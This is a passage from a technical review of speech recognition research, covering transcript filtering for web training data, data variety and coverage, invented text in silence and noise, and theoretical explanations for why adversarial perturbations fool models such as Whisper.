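Ngo and colleagues tested their filters on the smallest model, with 39 million parameters. The baseline data had passed only a check that both the speech and the text were in English.

| Transcripts removed | Hours left | Average WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,010,447 | 37.2 |
| Mostly capitals or mostly lower case | 1,367,506 | 32.4 |
| Any with repeated lines | 1,207,676 | 22.7 |
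| Repeated lines, or mostly capitals | 1,139,722 | 21.9 |
| Repeated lines, or mostly capitals or lower case | 944,106 | 22.6 |
| Poor match with a machine transcript | 908,923 | 20.7 |

Filtering out every transcript in which a line repeats the previous one removed 40% of the audio and lowered the WER by 14.5 points. Such repeats are common in automatic captions and misalign the text with the audio. A decoder trained on them may also learn to repeat itself, which adds insertion errors.

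The last filter compares the uploaded transcript with a machine-made one of the same recording. The machine transcript may have many small mistakes, but it shows roughly what someone said and when. If the two differ by more than 50% over the whole recording, the uploaded text probably belongs to something else. A second pass drops individual segments that differ by more than 70%. OpenAI had tried to keep machine transcripts out of Whisper's training data, whereas this filter uses them only to check the uploaded text.

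Filtering helped models of every size but helped the smallest most, so a large model would probably gain less than 16.5 points. The averages include LibriSpeech and do not separate familiar from unfamiliar speech. Cleaner transcripts make a better recogniser, but these figures don't show that they raise its effective robustness.

The Open Whisper-style Speech Models project (OWSM), led from Carnegie Mellon University, had worse trouble with uncleaned data. Peng, Shakeel and colleagues (*OWSM v4*, 2025) wanted to add YODAS, a collection of 370,000 hours of YouTube audio in 149 languages, to the training data. They realigned the text with the audio and dropped recordings whose language label looked wrong. After further training on the remaining 284,000 hours, an existing model's WER on Common Voice exceeded 100% in nine of eleven languages because the decoder got stuck repeating a few tokens.

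They then used a CTC model to score how well each short stretch of text matched its audio, and discarded any 30-second segment containing a stretch scoring in the worst 10% for its language. This left 166,000 hours. WER fell from 85.7% to 18.7% in German and from above 100% to 24.3% in English. Stricter thresholds helped some languages and hurt others.

After the cleaned audio was added to the project's older data, the largest OWSM encoder-decoder's average WER on audiobooks in eight languages fell from 15.5% to 9.4%. On long English presentations, the new 100-million-parameter model had a WER of 5.5%, compared with 5.7% for the old model with ten times as many parameters. The new models also use spectrograms with 128 frequency bands instead of 80, so the added data may not account for all of the improvement.

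The need for such filtering may be shrinking. Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *YODAS v3*, collected another 1.1 million hours, of which only 3.7% has subtitles that a person uploaded. In six of seven languages, models did best with no filtering by match score. In French, for example, dropping the worst 30% raised the WER from 17.2% to 21.8%. They suggest that YouTube's automatic captions have improved. But they used only about 100 hours of audio in each language except English, so filtering also left the models with very little training data. In English, with 4,500 hours, mild filtering lowered the WER slightly, from 15.9% to 15.3%.

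Language labels also remain a problem. Welsh is the second-largest language in the new collection, at about 25,000 hours, according to YouTube's language settings. That figure needs checking because most of the "Welsh" in Whisper's training data turned out to be English.

### More hours and more variety

Web audio differs from academic datasets in both amount and kind. To separate the effects of these differences, Ngo and colleagues trained 244-million-parameter models on either their own data or the 113,000 hours of English in OWSM's older, academic collection. They trained each model on a total of 113,000, 226,000 or 452,000 hours of audio.

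At the two smaller amounts, the web data gave a lower average WER on short recordings. At 452,000 hours, the gap was only 0.2 points. That is a surprisingly good result for the academic data, since training used the same academic recordings four times, while the web recordings were new throughout. However, the academic collection had an advantage because it includes the training portions of many of the test sets.

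The exceptions are CHiME-6 and CORAAL (interviews with African American speakers), where the web-trained models had lower WERs than the academic ones, and lower than their LibriSpeech scores would predict. The web-trained models also had a clearer lead on long recordings, probably because the web audio comes as whole recordings and the academic audio mostly as short clips.

Adding more web audio of the same kind helped much less. Ngo and colleagues trained the 74-million-parameter model on random samples of their data, from 50,000 hours to the full million, while holding the total amount of audio processed in training constant. Twenty times more data lowered the WER by 2.1 points on short recordings and 0.6 points on long ones. The paper's training settings imply that the model trained on each recording in the smallest sample about 45 times, and this repetition did little harm.

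The improvement was also uneven. WER fell by 0.9 points as the training data grew to 220,000 hours, stayed about level up to 880,000, then fell by another 1.5 points with the last sixth of the data. Random variation between training runs could explain part of that late drop. The model may also have been too small to use so much audio, although Whisper's English results had flattened in a similar way with a model ten times as large.

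*OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found the same flattening in other languages. The researchers trained one-billion-parameter models on random fractions of 180,000 hours from 25 public datasets. Recognition of Korean, Polish and Dutch improved little when the data grew eightfold, from 22,500 to 180,000 hours, but improved a great deal when they added another 180,000 hours from YODAS. They concluded that more data without more diversity soon stops helping.

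This is good evidence for variety, though some of the improvement could come from more hours of audio. The total only doubled, but the amount in a particular language may have grown much more. The cleaned version of YODAS, for instance, has about 11,000 hours of Korean.

The amount of training audio alone predicts accuracy rather poorly. Across the 102 languages of Fleurs, it explained only about half of the variation in the OWLS models' error rates, compared with 83% for Whisper. Spelling seems to matter, because languages written much as they sound, such as Spanish and Italian, often reached low error rates with less data than English or French.

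A larger model can partly make up for scarce data. For the 50 languages with the least audio, each with under 35 hours, the average WER fell from 59% to 45% when the model grew from one billion to nine billion parameters. For a given language, model size explained about 95% of the variation in error rate.

### Varied voices and varied words

Web audio varies both in what people say and in how they sound. In *Towards Pretraining Robust ASR Foundation Model with Acoustic-Aware Data Augmentation*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2025) investigated which matters more, using the Whisper base architecture.

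The first experiment used training data with varied words but uniform sound. A speech synthesiser read sentences from a collection of 11 million conversations in a single voice. The model needed less than 2% of this material to reach a WER near 0% on the synthetic voice. On real speech, its WER was above 100%, and it repeated single letters or words.

Training on 54 synthetic voices, with random changes in speed, pitch and loudness, lowered the WER on LibriSpeech to about 70–80%. The model now recognised some words, but its output was still useless. Further training pushed the WER back above 100%, presumably because the model was increasingly overfitting to the synthetic speech.

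The other experiment kept the words fixed and varied the sound. The researchers took the 960 hours of LibriSpeech and randomly altered the pitch and loudness of the voices, the length of the vowels and the strength of the frequencies within them. These are the WERs in percent on audiobooks, children talking about science (MyST), younger children (ENNI) and English with foreign accents (L2-Arctic):

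| Training | Hours heard, at most | LibriSpeech test-clean | MyST | ENNI | L2-Arctic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, unaltered | 20,000 | 14.85 | 77.28 | 90.44 | 56.57 |
| with SpecAugment | 20,000 | 13.34 | 64.96 | 92.25 | 46.11 |
| with Mixup | 20,000 | 10.44 | 64.77 | 85.99 | 44.54 |
| with altered voices | 20,000 | 11.27 | 63.08 | 82.42 | 44.90 |
| with altered voices | 60,000 | 8.58 | 58.04 | 82.67 | 40.28 |
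| Whisper base | 680,000 | 5.93 | 31.74 | 50.88 | 21.99 |

The paper's headline result is a WER reduction of "up to 19.24%", measured in percentage points. WER on MyST fell from 77.28% to 58.04%, a relative reduction of about a quarter.

The paper also compares a model that trained for up to 60,000 hours with one that stopped at 20,000. With equal training length, altering the voices lowered the WER by 14.2 points. SpecAugment, which blanks out parts of the spectrogram, lowered it by 12.3 points, and Mixup, an older method that blends training examples, did slightly better than voice alteration on foreign accents. The results therefore support augmentation in general much more strongly than voice alteration in particular.

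Liu and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on acoustic variety. Their first experiment shows that a recogniser needs this variety. To show that varied wording matters less, they would also have had to train a model on thousands of real voices reading the same few sentences, which they did not do.

Lee, Kim and Chun (2026), in *ASKD-Whisper*, later froze the encoder of Whisper large-v3 and replaced its decoder with a much smaller one trained on about 1,600 hours. On two datasets new to that decoder, the WER barely changed, rising from 9.54% to 9.59% on European Parliament speeches and from 10.0% to 10.2% on podcasts and YouTube videos. This result also suggests that most of the generalisation is in the encoder. However, the new decoder learned partly by imitating the old one, so it may have learned more than it could have from the 1,600 hours alone.

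Radford and colleagues proposed a decoder-free version of Whisper to test how much the decoder contributes. OWSM's largest CTC model is close to that version. Peng and colleagues measured the OWSM model's average WER at 7.44% on the Open ASR Leaderboard's English tests, compared with 7.47% for Whisper large-v3.

### Generalisation or coverage

These findings have two possible explanations. A model trained on varied data may learn something about speech in general that applies to speakers and rooms unlike any in that data. Or a million hours of web audio may already contain speech like that in every test set, in which case the tests are not really out of distribution.

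The results with synthetic voices support the coverage explanation, because a model trained on a huge variety of sentences in those voices failed on human speech. The OWLS results also support it, since accuracy in a language improved only when new kinds of recording were added. Chen and colleagues also tested their models on Quechua, which was absent from the training data, and found no benefit from size. The smallest model had a character error rate (like WER, but counting characters) of 36.9%, and the largest, with 72 times as many parameters, had 41.3%. When given three transcribed examples with each recording, the largest model improved to 28.1%.

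Results on CHiME-6 and CORAAL are often the best evidence for generalisation, because neither the web nor the academic models trained on those datasets. But online video includes plenty of kitchen conversations and African American speakers. Ngo's comparison shows that web audio prepares a model better for such speech, but that could be because the model generalises to unfamiliar speech or because it trained on similar speech.

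ENNI, a partly proprietary set of recordings of young children, is a harder case for the coverage view. Liu and colleagues state that it was not in Whisper's training data. Whisper base still had a word error rate of 50.88%, compared with 82% for the best model trained on LibriSpeech, so its advantage does not come from training on the test recordings. It may well come from training on other young children's speech, though the high error rate suggests that Whisper's training data contained too little of it.

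Contamination is a cruder form of coverage, in which the training data contains the test material itself. Ngo and colleagues searched their 17 million transcripts for any run of ten tokens from the TED-LIUM test set and found matches in only 286, which they removed. The paper describes this check only for TED-LIUM. Because the check compares text, it could also miss a test recording with a bad transcript, and *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) points out that web transcripts are often wrong or partly invented.

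The effect of contamination depends on its form. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* compared recognisers whose language models were trained with or without the text of the test sentences. The language models exposed to those sentences gave them much higher probabilities, but the recognisers' error rates differed only slightly. Training on the test audio is more serious. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports a WER of 25.6% for its own model and examines several lower published WERs. One earlier model had been trained directly on the test set. Another scored 17.1% on a held-out part of the radio broadcasts used to train it, and a third scored 12.1% after training on 1,033 hours, about half of them from the group that made the test.

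On balance, coverage in the broad sense explains most of these experiments' results, and copies of test recordings in the training data probably explain little. A cleaner test would remove one kind of speech, such as children's, from a large web dataset, train a model on the rest, and measure how much worse it recognises that kind of speech. OLMoASR's open data makes this possible in principle.

### Children, accents and languages with little data

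If coverage matters this much, recognisers should fail on speech that is rare online. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested seven widely used ones on real recordings of groups that standard tests leave out. The scores are WERs for English and character error rates for Chinese, in percent:

| Recogniser | Accents, English | Children, English | Over-50s, English | Accents, Chinese | Children, Chinese | Older adults, Chinese |
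|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 4.1 | 21.7 | 0.2 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.6 | 29.4 | 1.1 | 40.7 | 39.9 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 25.1 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 58.6 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 18.2 | 0.7 | 62.5 | 55.3 | 41.4 |
| Scribe V1 | 2.2 | 29.3 | 0.8 | 37.9 | 65.1 | 42.3 |
| Nova 2 | 6.6 | 27.4 | 2.9 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.8 | 26.7 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 23.4 | 18.6 |

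Foreign accents in English now cause few errors, at least in clean recordings. Children's speech remains difficult for every system. People who transcribed samples from the benchmark had an average error rate of 4.7%, so the speech itself was intelligible.

Testing on synthetic speech would have hidden Whisper large-v3's difficulty with children's speech. The model got 3.7% of the words wrong when Tay and colleagues had a synthesiser read the English children's sentences in a childlike voice, compared with 21.7% for the real children. The synthesiser reproduced the high pitch but not the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation.

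Qwen2-Audio is much less accurate than the best systems on English accents, yet on regional Mandarin it makes a fifth as many errors as its nearest rival. Tay and colleagues think its Chinese training data covers more kinds of speech. The Chinese test recordings come from existing datasets, so the model may also have trained on closely related material.

Systems trained on less varied data also do poorly on meetings. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a two-billion-parameter recogniser, built on a language model, that was trained on neither TED talks nor the AMI meetings. Its WER on TED talks was 3.85%, about the same as Whisper's. On AMI, its WER was 55.96% with headsets and 87.88% with a distant microphone, compared with 16.9% and 36.4% for Whisper large-v2. Further training by reinforcement learning removed many of the words it had wrongly inserted.

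Most of the world's languages are worse off than any of these groups. OWSM's CTC model improved on the model from two versions earlier in all 102 Fleurs languages, but Peng and colleagues list only 21 in which the newer model's error rate is below 20%.

### Invented text in silence, noise and speech

Recognisers trained on varied data still write words that nobody said. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tested Whisper small on 630 clips of silence, room noise, music and everyday sounds. With ordinary decoding, the model wrote words for 96.2% of them. Across six sizes of Whisper, larger models made fewer errors on speech but were not reliably better at avoiding this problem.

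A simple classifier could separate speech from non-speech using the internal state of Whisper's decoder after its first layer. Thresholding Whisper's built-in no-speech score reduced the share of clips with invented words to 4.3%, while rejecting at most 10% of real speech. A separate speech detector placed in front of Whisper reduced it to 1.3% within the same limit. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same clips on which they report results, so results on other clips may be worse.

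Making the decoder more likely to stop is riskier. Training the model to favour its end-of-text token cut invented text to 0.2% of clips but left 67.7% of the real speech clips with empty transcripts.

Pauses inside speech can also make recognisers invent words. Tay and colleagues inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, between fragments of otherwise intact recordings. The average WER of the seven recognisers rose from 19.9% to 87.6% on English conversation, but only from 4.1% to 6.7% on English sentences read aloud. Very short utterances were also hard, with WERs between 38.7% and 73.9% for English phrases of fewer than six words. One reason the researchers suggest is that developers often remove very short clips from training data, which would be another gap in coverage.

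*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) examines invented text in transcripts of unaltered speech. People checked the output of seven recognisers on 3,611 clips of company earnings calls and marked any text with no phonetic connection to the audio. Such text appeared in 21.4% to 43.8% of transcripts, depending on the model. Whisper large-v2 had the highest rate, and large-v3 had a rate of 23.8%. The researchers chose clips on which the models disagreed most, so these rates are far higher than a user would normally see.

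On ordinary test sets, the hallucination rate depends heavily on the recordings. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two recognisers built on language models, using an automatic definition of hallucination. It found few hallucinations in European Parliament speeches but a rate of up to 20% in noisier telephone calls.

On average, ten phrases accounted for 55% of a model's inventions in the earnings calls, and "thank you", "okay" and "you" were among the most common for all seven models. Many inventions were harmless, but a language model graded at least a quarter of each recogniser's as severe, meaning that they changed or contradicted what the speaker meant.

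Larger models may make the remaining invented text harder to spot. Chen and colleagues gave their OWLS models speech in other languages and told them to transcribe it as English. Volunteers rated how much sense the output made from 1 to 5, and the smallest model scored 1.9 and the nine-billion-parameter model 4.8. WER is little help in finding invented text, since Barański and colleagues found it in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%.

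## Why broad data does not protect against adversarial inputs

Whisper's training audio probably included speech similar to the unfamiliar speech it handles well, which explains a good deal of its success. But the absence of adversarial sounds from the training data is not enough to explain why attacks work. No web recording contains a sound computed against Whisper's weights, but Whisper had never heard the particular white noise in OpenAI's tests either, and it coped fairly well. We also need to explain how computed sounds differ from the other new sounds that a well-trained model can handle.

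Researchers developed most of the candidate explanations using image classifiers, so the measurements on speech are a chance to test them in another domain.

### Geometry in 160,000 dimensions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, gave the general rule behind the factor of 400 by which a worst-case change to ten seconds of audio can outdo a random one. Such a recording is a point in a space of d = 160,000 dimensions, one for each sample. Suppose that a model chooses between two words using a linear score

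s(x) = w · x + b

and picks the first word when the score is positive. An added sound δ changes the score by w · δ. Of all the sounds with norm r, the most harmful one points straight along w and moves the score by r‖w‖. A random sound spreads its energy evenly over all d directions, so on average only 1/d of that energy lies along w. It typically moves the score by r‖w‖/√d. Therefore

worst-case change / typical random change = √d = 400

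Random noise therefore has to be 20 log₁₀ 400, or 52 dB, louder than the worst-case perturbation to do the same harm. Halving the length of the recording lowers this figure by only 3 dB.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that roughly the same ratio holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between two classes is flat enough. The condition is demanding. For random noise in 160,000 dimensions, the tightest curve in the boundary must have a radius at least 800,000 times the distance to the nearest error. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model can violate it and still show the ratio.)

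If an attacker can use only m randomly chosen directions in a d-dimensional input, the smallest harmful perturbation grows by a factor of √(d/m). With 1% of the directions, the attacker needs ten times the amplitude. On four image networks, the measured values were within 10% of this prediction. An attacker who controls only a small fraction of the directions can therefore still succeed with a much smaller perturbation than random noise would require.

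In Olivier and Raj's tests of Whisper large, adversarial noise computed with PGD at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB did about as much harm as white noise at 0 dB. The white noise therefore needed about 100 times the amplitude to do the same harm, whereas the linear model predicts 400 times.

Part of the missing 12 dB may be the fault of the search, since stronger attacks on Whisper do more damage than the PGD of 2022. But the linear model also leaves out several things about speech recognition:

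- A transcript involves many decisions. At a typical reading speed, a word takes about 0.4 seconds. If each word depended only on its own 6,400 samples, the ratio would be √6,400 = 80, or 38 dB. This is suspiciously close to the measured figure, and I would not read much into it, because Whisper also uses the surrounding audio.
- Random noise does not cancel out completely. Whisper works from the energy in each frequency band, and added noise almost always raises the energy in bands that were quiet. This makes random noise more harmful than a linear score suggests.
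- White noise at 0 dB is a huge change to a recording. Even a boundary that looks flat close to the original may curve a good deal before the noise reaches it.

The type of noise also matters. White noise is spread evenly across all directions of the input space, but pub chatter has most of its energy at the frequencies of speech, where a recogniser is sensitive. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the analysis to such correlated noise. For linear classifiers, its √d rule assumes that the weight vector w points in a random direction, which is unlikely for a model trained on speech.

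Geometry explains why a model can withstand loud noise and fail on a faint perturbation. This explanation does not involve training data, and since every model receives the same number of audio samples as input, it implies roughly the same power ratio between noise and an equally harmful perturbation for all of them. The SpeechBrain model in Olivier and Raj's study is an exception. PGD at 35 dB SNR harmed it less than white noise at 0 dB, so its ratio was below 35 dB when measured with PGD.

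### Errors in noise and the nearest adversarial error

If the ratio were fixed, a model that learned to withstand louder noise would also withstand louder perturbations. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued for something close to this. They took an image x and added Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. If a linear model gets a fraction μ of these noisy copies wrong, the distance from x to the nearest error is

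distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For μ = 1% it is −2.33. In a small photograph with 3,072 numbers and σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original. An error rate of 1% on such copies implies an error only 0.23 away.

The same formula shows that a low error rate in noise guarantees little protection against attacks on speech models. Suppose that a linear model gets a certain word wrong in one of every hundred copies of a ten-second recording with white noise added at 0 dB SNR. The smallest perturbation that causes the error then has an SNR of about 45 dB. If training made the error ten thousand times rarer, at one copy in a million, that SNR would fall only to about 38 dB, and an attacker would need a perturbation only about 6 dB louder.

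Ford and colleagues found that real image classifiers mostly followed the formula. They also used a theorem that holds for error sets of any shape. If a model gets a fraction μ of noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Noisy inputs therefore cannot be far from errors unless the model's errors on them are extremely rare. The theorem does not cover the clean original, where the only evidence is that networks behaved much like linear models.

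Whisper's results seem to support the link between robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial inputs. WER in white noise and WER under PGD at 40 dB were both nearly two-thirds lower for the largest multilingual model than for the smallest, and all five multilingual models rank in the same order on both tests. When the four English-only models are included, only base and base.en swap places between the two rankings, and the correlation between the two WERs is about 0.97.

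The SpeechBrain model is an exception. Under PGD attacks it did about as well as Whisper models of similar size, but in white noise it did about as badly as tiny.en, which has a quarter as many parameters.

The simplest interpretation is that model size affects both out-of-distribution and adversarial error, while training data mainly affects out-of-distribution error. Comparing Whisper models with each other mostly shows the effect of size. The comparison with SpeechBrain also reflects differences in training data, and there lower out-of-distribution error no longer goes with lower adversarial error.

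One comparison model is weak evidence, but Ford and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in image models. Training on noisy images improved tolerance of noise more than it increased the distance to the nearest error, while adversarial training did the reverse. One adversarially trained model for handwritten digits resisted small perturbations better but was no more tolerant of noise. The two properties are linked, but training can improve one much more than the other.

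The link looks even more doubtful in *Speech Robust Bench*, which is a wider test. Of the nine main English models, NVIDIA's Parakeet transducer had the best white-noise score, at 1.6, and wav2vec 2.0 large had the worst, at 26.0. Yet wav2vec 2.0 did best when Shah and colleagues attacked each recording. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between white-noise and attack scores is −0.6, but it should be positive if the link holds. This result deserves less weight than the SpeechBrain one because the attack probably worked badly on wav2vec 2.0.

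### Training on the average, attacking the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training recordings. Protection against an attacker calls for minimising the average of the largest loss that any permitted perturbation of each recording can cause.

More web audio improves the estimate of a model's average error on naturally occurring audio. It adds new voices, rooms and noises, each weighted by how often it occurs. A perturbation computed to cause errors almost never occurs naturally, so a model can fail badly on it without worsening its training score.

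The linear model gives an idea of how rare such sounds are. In 160,000 dimensions, the probability that a random sound does at least one-twentieth as much harm as the worst sound of the same loudness is about 3 in 10⁸⁹, because that much harm is 20 standard deviations from the average. Whisper's 680,000 hours of audio amount to about 82 million 30-second segments, so even a million times more audio would make no difference.

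Real recordings are not white noise, and a recogniser is not linear, so the number itself means little. But there is good evidence that harmful perturbations are very specific. Zhang and colleagues' perturbation for HuBERT lost nearly all its effect when they shifted it in time. A web recording would therefore contain a harmful perturbation only if it had almost exactly the right waveform at the right moment.

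This explanation fits the finding that training on web audio, which contains noise, echo and accents, reduces errors on them. It also fits the SpeechBrain comparison, in which broad data helped with white noise but hardly at all with PGD attacks. If it is correct, changing the training objective should help even when the recordings stay the same.

Nafez and colleagues tested something close to this prediction. They further trained four public models on Common Voice recordings, with and without perturbed copies. Standard adversarial training reduced the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 42.8%. Adding almost a thousand hours of ordinary speech in their Polish experiment had barely lowered the WER under attack.

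The training objective does not penalise a model's response to computed sounds, but this alone does not explain why the response is harmful, since the model could have happened to ignore the sounds.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a reason why models respond to such small changes: the changes alter patterns that really do help with the task. A feature, in their sense, is any function f that turns an input into a number. For a choice between two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define

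- a useful feature: the average of y · f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ > 0;
- a robustly useful feature: the average of the smallest y · f(x + δ), over all permitted δ, is at least γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature is fragile, or "non-robust", if an attacker can remove or reverse its relation to the label with a permitted perturbation. Ordinary training does not penalise a model for relying on such a feature. People may not notice the feature at all, so a change that seems meaningless to them can change the model's output.

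The best evidence comes from an experiment with small photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to another, randomly chosen class, and then relabelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the labels look random. A new classifier trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of normal photographs, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. The perturbations must have contained real information that a classifier can use to recognise cats.

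In a harsher version, they chose each false label according to the true one, so that every dog was labelled a cat, for example. The visible content of each image therefore pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The new classifier still identified 43.7% of normal photographs correctly.

If this holds for speech, it suggests why broad data improves generalisation but does not protect against adversarial inputs. When the training data includes phone calls and lectures as well as audiobooks, a pattern that predicts words only in audiobooks becomes less useful, so the model relies on it less and generalises better. But a faint pattern that predicts words in all three stays useful however broad the data becomes, and an attacker can still change it.

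Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that all adversarial examples work this way. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguished those that alter predictive features shared across models from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one trained model. They trained four more copies of an image classifier from different random starting points. If a perturbation aimed at the first copy also changed the output of the others, it had probably altered a feature that all the copies used. The researchers counted it as a bug if the other copies' outputs stayed the same.

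Many of the weakest successful perturbations were bugs, while stronger ones mostly altered shared features. The two kinds also behaved differently when the researchers slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured the images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false label 95% of the time, but images designed to fool only one copy of the model went back to their true label about 86% of the time.

Some adversarial perturbations seem to depend on quirks of one model and seem unlikely to reflect general facts about speech. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations for DeepSpeech stopped working after very faint random noise was added, and many targeted perturbations for Whisper failed when the same weights ran at a different numerical precision.

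### Transfer between speech models

A perturbation should transfer between models that rely on the same fragile feature, because changing that feature will make both fail. In images, Ilyas and colleagues found that perturbations transferred best to the architectures that learned most from the relabelled photographs. In speech, targeted attacks long seemed to contradict the theory, because they failed to transfer even between near-identical copies of Deep Speech 2. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) reports that Abdullah and colleagues attributed this to properties of the older models, including recurrent networks and the large number of possible outputs.

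Olivier and colleagues showed that the answer depends on how the models learned. They computed perturbations for 85 LibriSpeech recordings at an SNR of about 30 dB, using wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together. Both models first learn from untranscribed audio by predicting hidden parts of it, which is called self-supervised pretraining. The researchers stopped each search where a third such model came closest to writing the target sentence, then tried the sounds on 12 other recognisers:

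| How the attacked models learned | Number of models | Match with target sentence (%) | WER against true transcript, capped at 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining on the same kind of audiobooks | 6 | 50–81 | 100 |
| Self-supervised pretraining on other or more varied speech | 2 | 20–22 | 100 |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–8 | 63–91 |

(The match is 100% minus the WER measured against the target sentence, or zero if that is negative.)

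To check that pretraining was the cause, the researchers trained wav2vec 2.0 models with and without it. Attacks transferred between pretrained and unpretrained models, in either direction, gave a character-level match with the target below 12%. The match was about 20% between two unpretrained models, no better than between two unrelated sentences. The unpretrained models' lower accuracy does not explain the poor transfer, because a pretrained model with only ten hours of transcribed training data had about the same WER, and attacks from larger pretrained models still transferred to it with a match of about 43%.

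One proposed explanation is that transcription needs only some of the information in speech. High and low frequencies repeat much of the same information, for example, so two recognisers can learn different parts of the signal and both do well. Predicting missing audio requires nearly all the information, so models pretrained this way have more features in common.

Olivier and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks transfer when targeted ones don't because producing a whole chosen sentence requires many features to match at once. They tested this with an easier target, adding "But" to the start of the transcript. These attacks transferred between five small models trained without self-supervision 18% of the time on average. With image classifiers, they made the target harder by specifying the order of the model's top few guesses. Transfer then dropped from above 30% to about chance, although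 the attack still worked on the original model more than 95% of the time.

I find this fairly convincing as an account of transfer, though the researchers did not measure whether pretrained models share more features. The attacks also seem to exploit a mixture of features and bugs, since they transferred only when the search used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network at each step. Without dropout, the search succeeded faster on the original model, but the sounds did not work on other models. Dropout presumably forces the attacker to find changes that do not depend on one exact set of connections.

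Later results are mostly consistent with this. Nafez and colleagues found strong transfer from public models to adapted versions of them, which start with identical weights and so should share nearly all their features. Liao and colleagues found that perturbations added to the waveform transferred poorly from Whisper small to CTC models, while changes to learned speech features transferred better. The muting sounds, however, worked on almost any recording but never on a Whisper model that was not used to find them, so a weakness can affect almost all speech but be specific to one model.

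More pretraining data may even help an attacker who lacks the target's weights. Perturbations computed on a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on 60,000 hours of audio transferred better to four of five other models than those from one pretrained on 960 hours. Both collections were audiobooks, so this result shows an effect of more data but is weak evidence about more varied data.

### One early mistake and the words after it

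The remaining explanation applies only to models that generate text token by token, where one wrong word can lead to errors in many later words.

Suppose a perturbation has a 2% chance of changing each word in a 25-word sentence. If the errors are independent, the expected WER is 2%. If the first error makes every later word wrong, the expected WER is about 22%. Real decoders often recover after an error, so 22% is an upper limit for this example.

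This account fits the trouble Olivier and Raj had with the first token of their target sentence. It also fits the long stretches of unrelated text that Whisper can produce under attack.

The clearest prediction is that CTC models should suffer less. In the benchmark of Shah and colleagues they did so on average, but Parakeet CTC was a counterexample. The attacks that Nafez and colleagues ran on four undefended public models give a more recent comparison. These are averages over Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, with the character error rate (CER) alongside WER:

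| Model | Type | WER under attack (%) | CER under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | encoder-decoder | 148 | 83 |
| Whisper medium | encoder-decoder | 143 | 85 |
| MMS-1B | CTC | 137 | 72 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, multilingual | CTC | 115 | 62 |

All four models have very high WERs under attack. CER is more informative here, because a CTC model that gets one letter wrong in every word has a WER of 100% even if most of its letters are correct. The CTC models have somewhat lower CERs than Whisper. Olivier and colleagues put the CER between two random English sentences at 80–85%, so Whisper's output under attack was hardly closer to the correct transcript than an unrelated sentence.

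Decoding therefore probably makes attacks on Whisper worse, but it can't be the main cause, because models without a decoder fail nearly as badly. More fundamentally, decoding explains how a mistake spreads through a transcript, but not why adversarial perturbations cause so many more mistakes than random noise. A mistake caused by pub noise can spread just as easily as one caused by PGD.

A cleaner test would perturb only the first second of each recording and count the errors in words spoken after it. If the encoder's use of surrounding audio causes these later errors, a CTC model with a similar encoder should make them too.

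### Which explanations compete

Most of these ideas are compatible. Geometry explains how much more harm a computed sound can do than a random one, and the training objective explains why ordinary data doesn't prevent that harm. The attacker does this by changing fragile features, and decoding can then multiply the resulting errors.

There are two disagreements. One is whether making models more robust to noise should also make them more robust to attacks. The noise-error link implies that it should, but the average-error account implies that it need not. The other is whether perturbations change patterns that are really predictive or exploit quirks of a single model. Both seem to happen, and the proportion probably depends on how loud the perturbation is and how the attacker searches for it.

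The most useful experiment would be to attack models that differ only in their training data. Whisper and the SpeechBrain model also differ in size and design. In their Polish experiment, Nafez and colleagues varied the amount of one kind of speech and computed the perturbations on a different model. Ngo and colleagues' 2025 comparison is a good starting point because its web-trained and academic models share an architecture and training length.

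A tester could take two such models and find the level of white noise that gives each a WER of, say, 30%, then find the level of PGD that does the same. Levels in decibels are easier to compare than WERs, which stop being meaningful near 100%. The test speech should be unfamiliar to both models, and the attacks should include several search methods. If the web-trained model tolerates white noise 10 dB louder, the explanations predict different things:

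| Explanation | Predicted result for the web-trained model |
|---|---|
| Geometry and the noise-error link | It also tolerates perturbations about 10 dB louder |
| Training on average error | It tolerates perturbations hardly any louder |
| Fragile features | It remains vulnerable, and its perturbations transfer best to models that learned similar features |
| Token-by-token decoding | Both models do better under attack with a CTC output layer, whatever their data |

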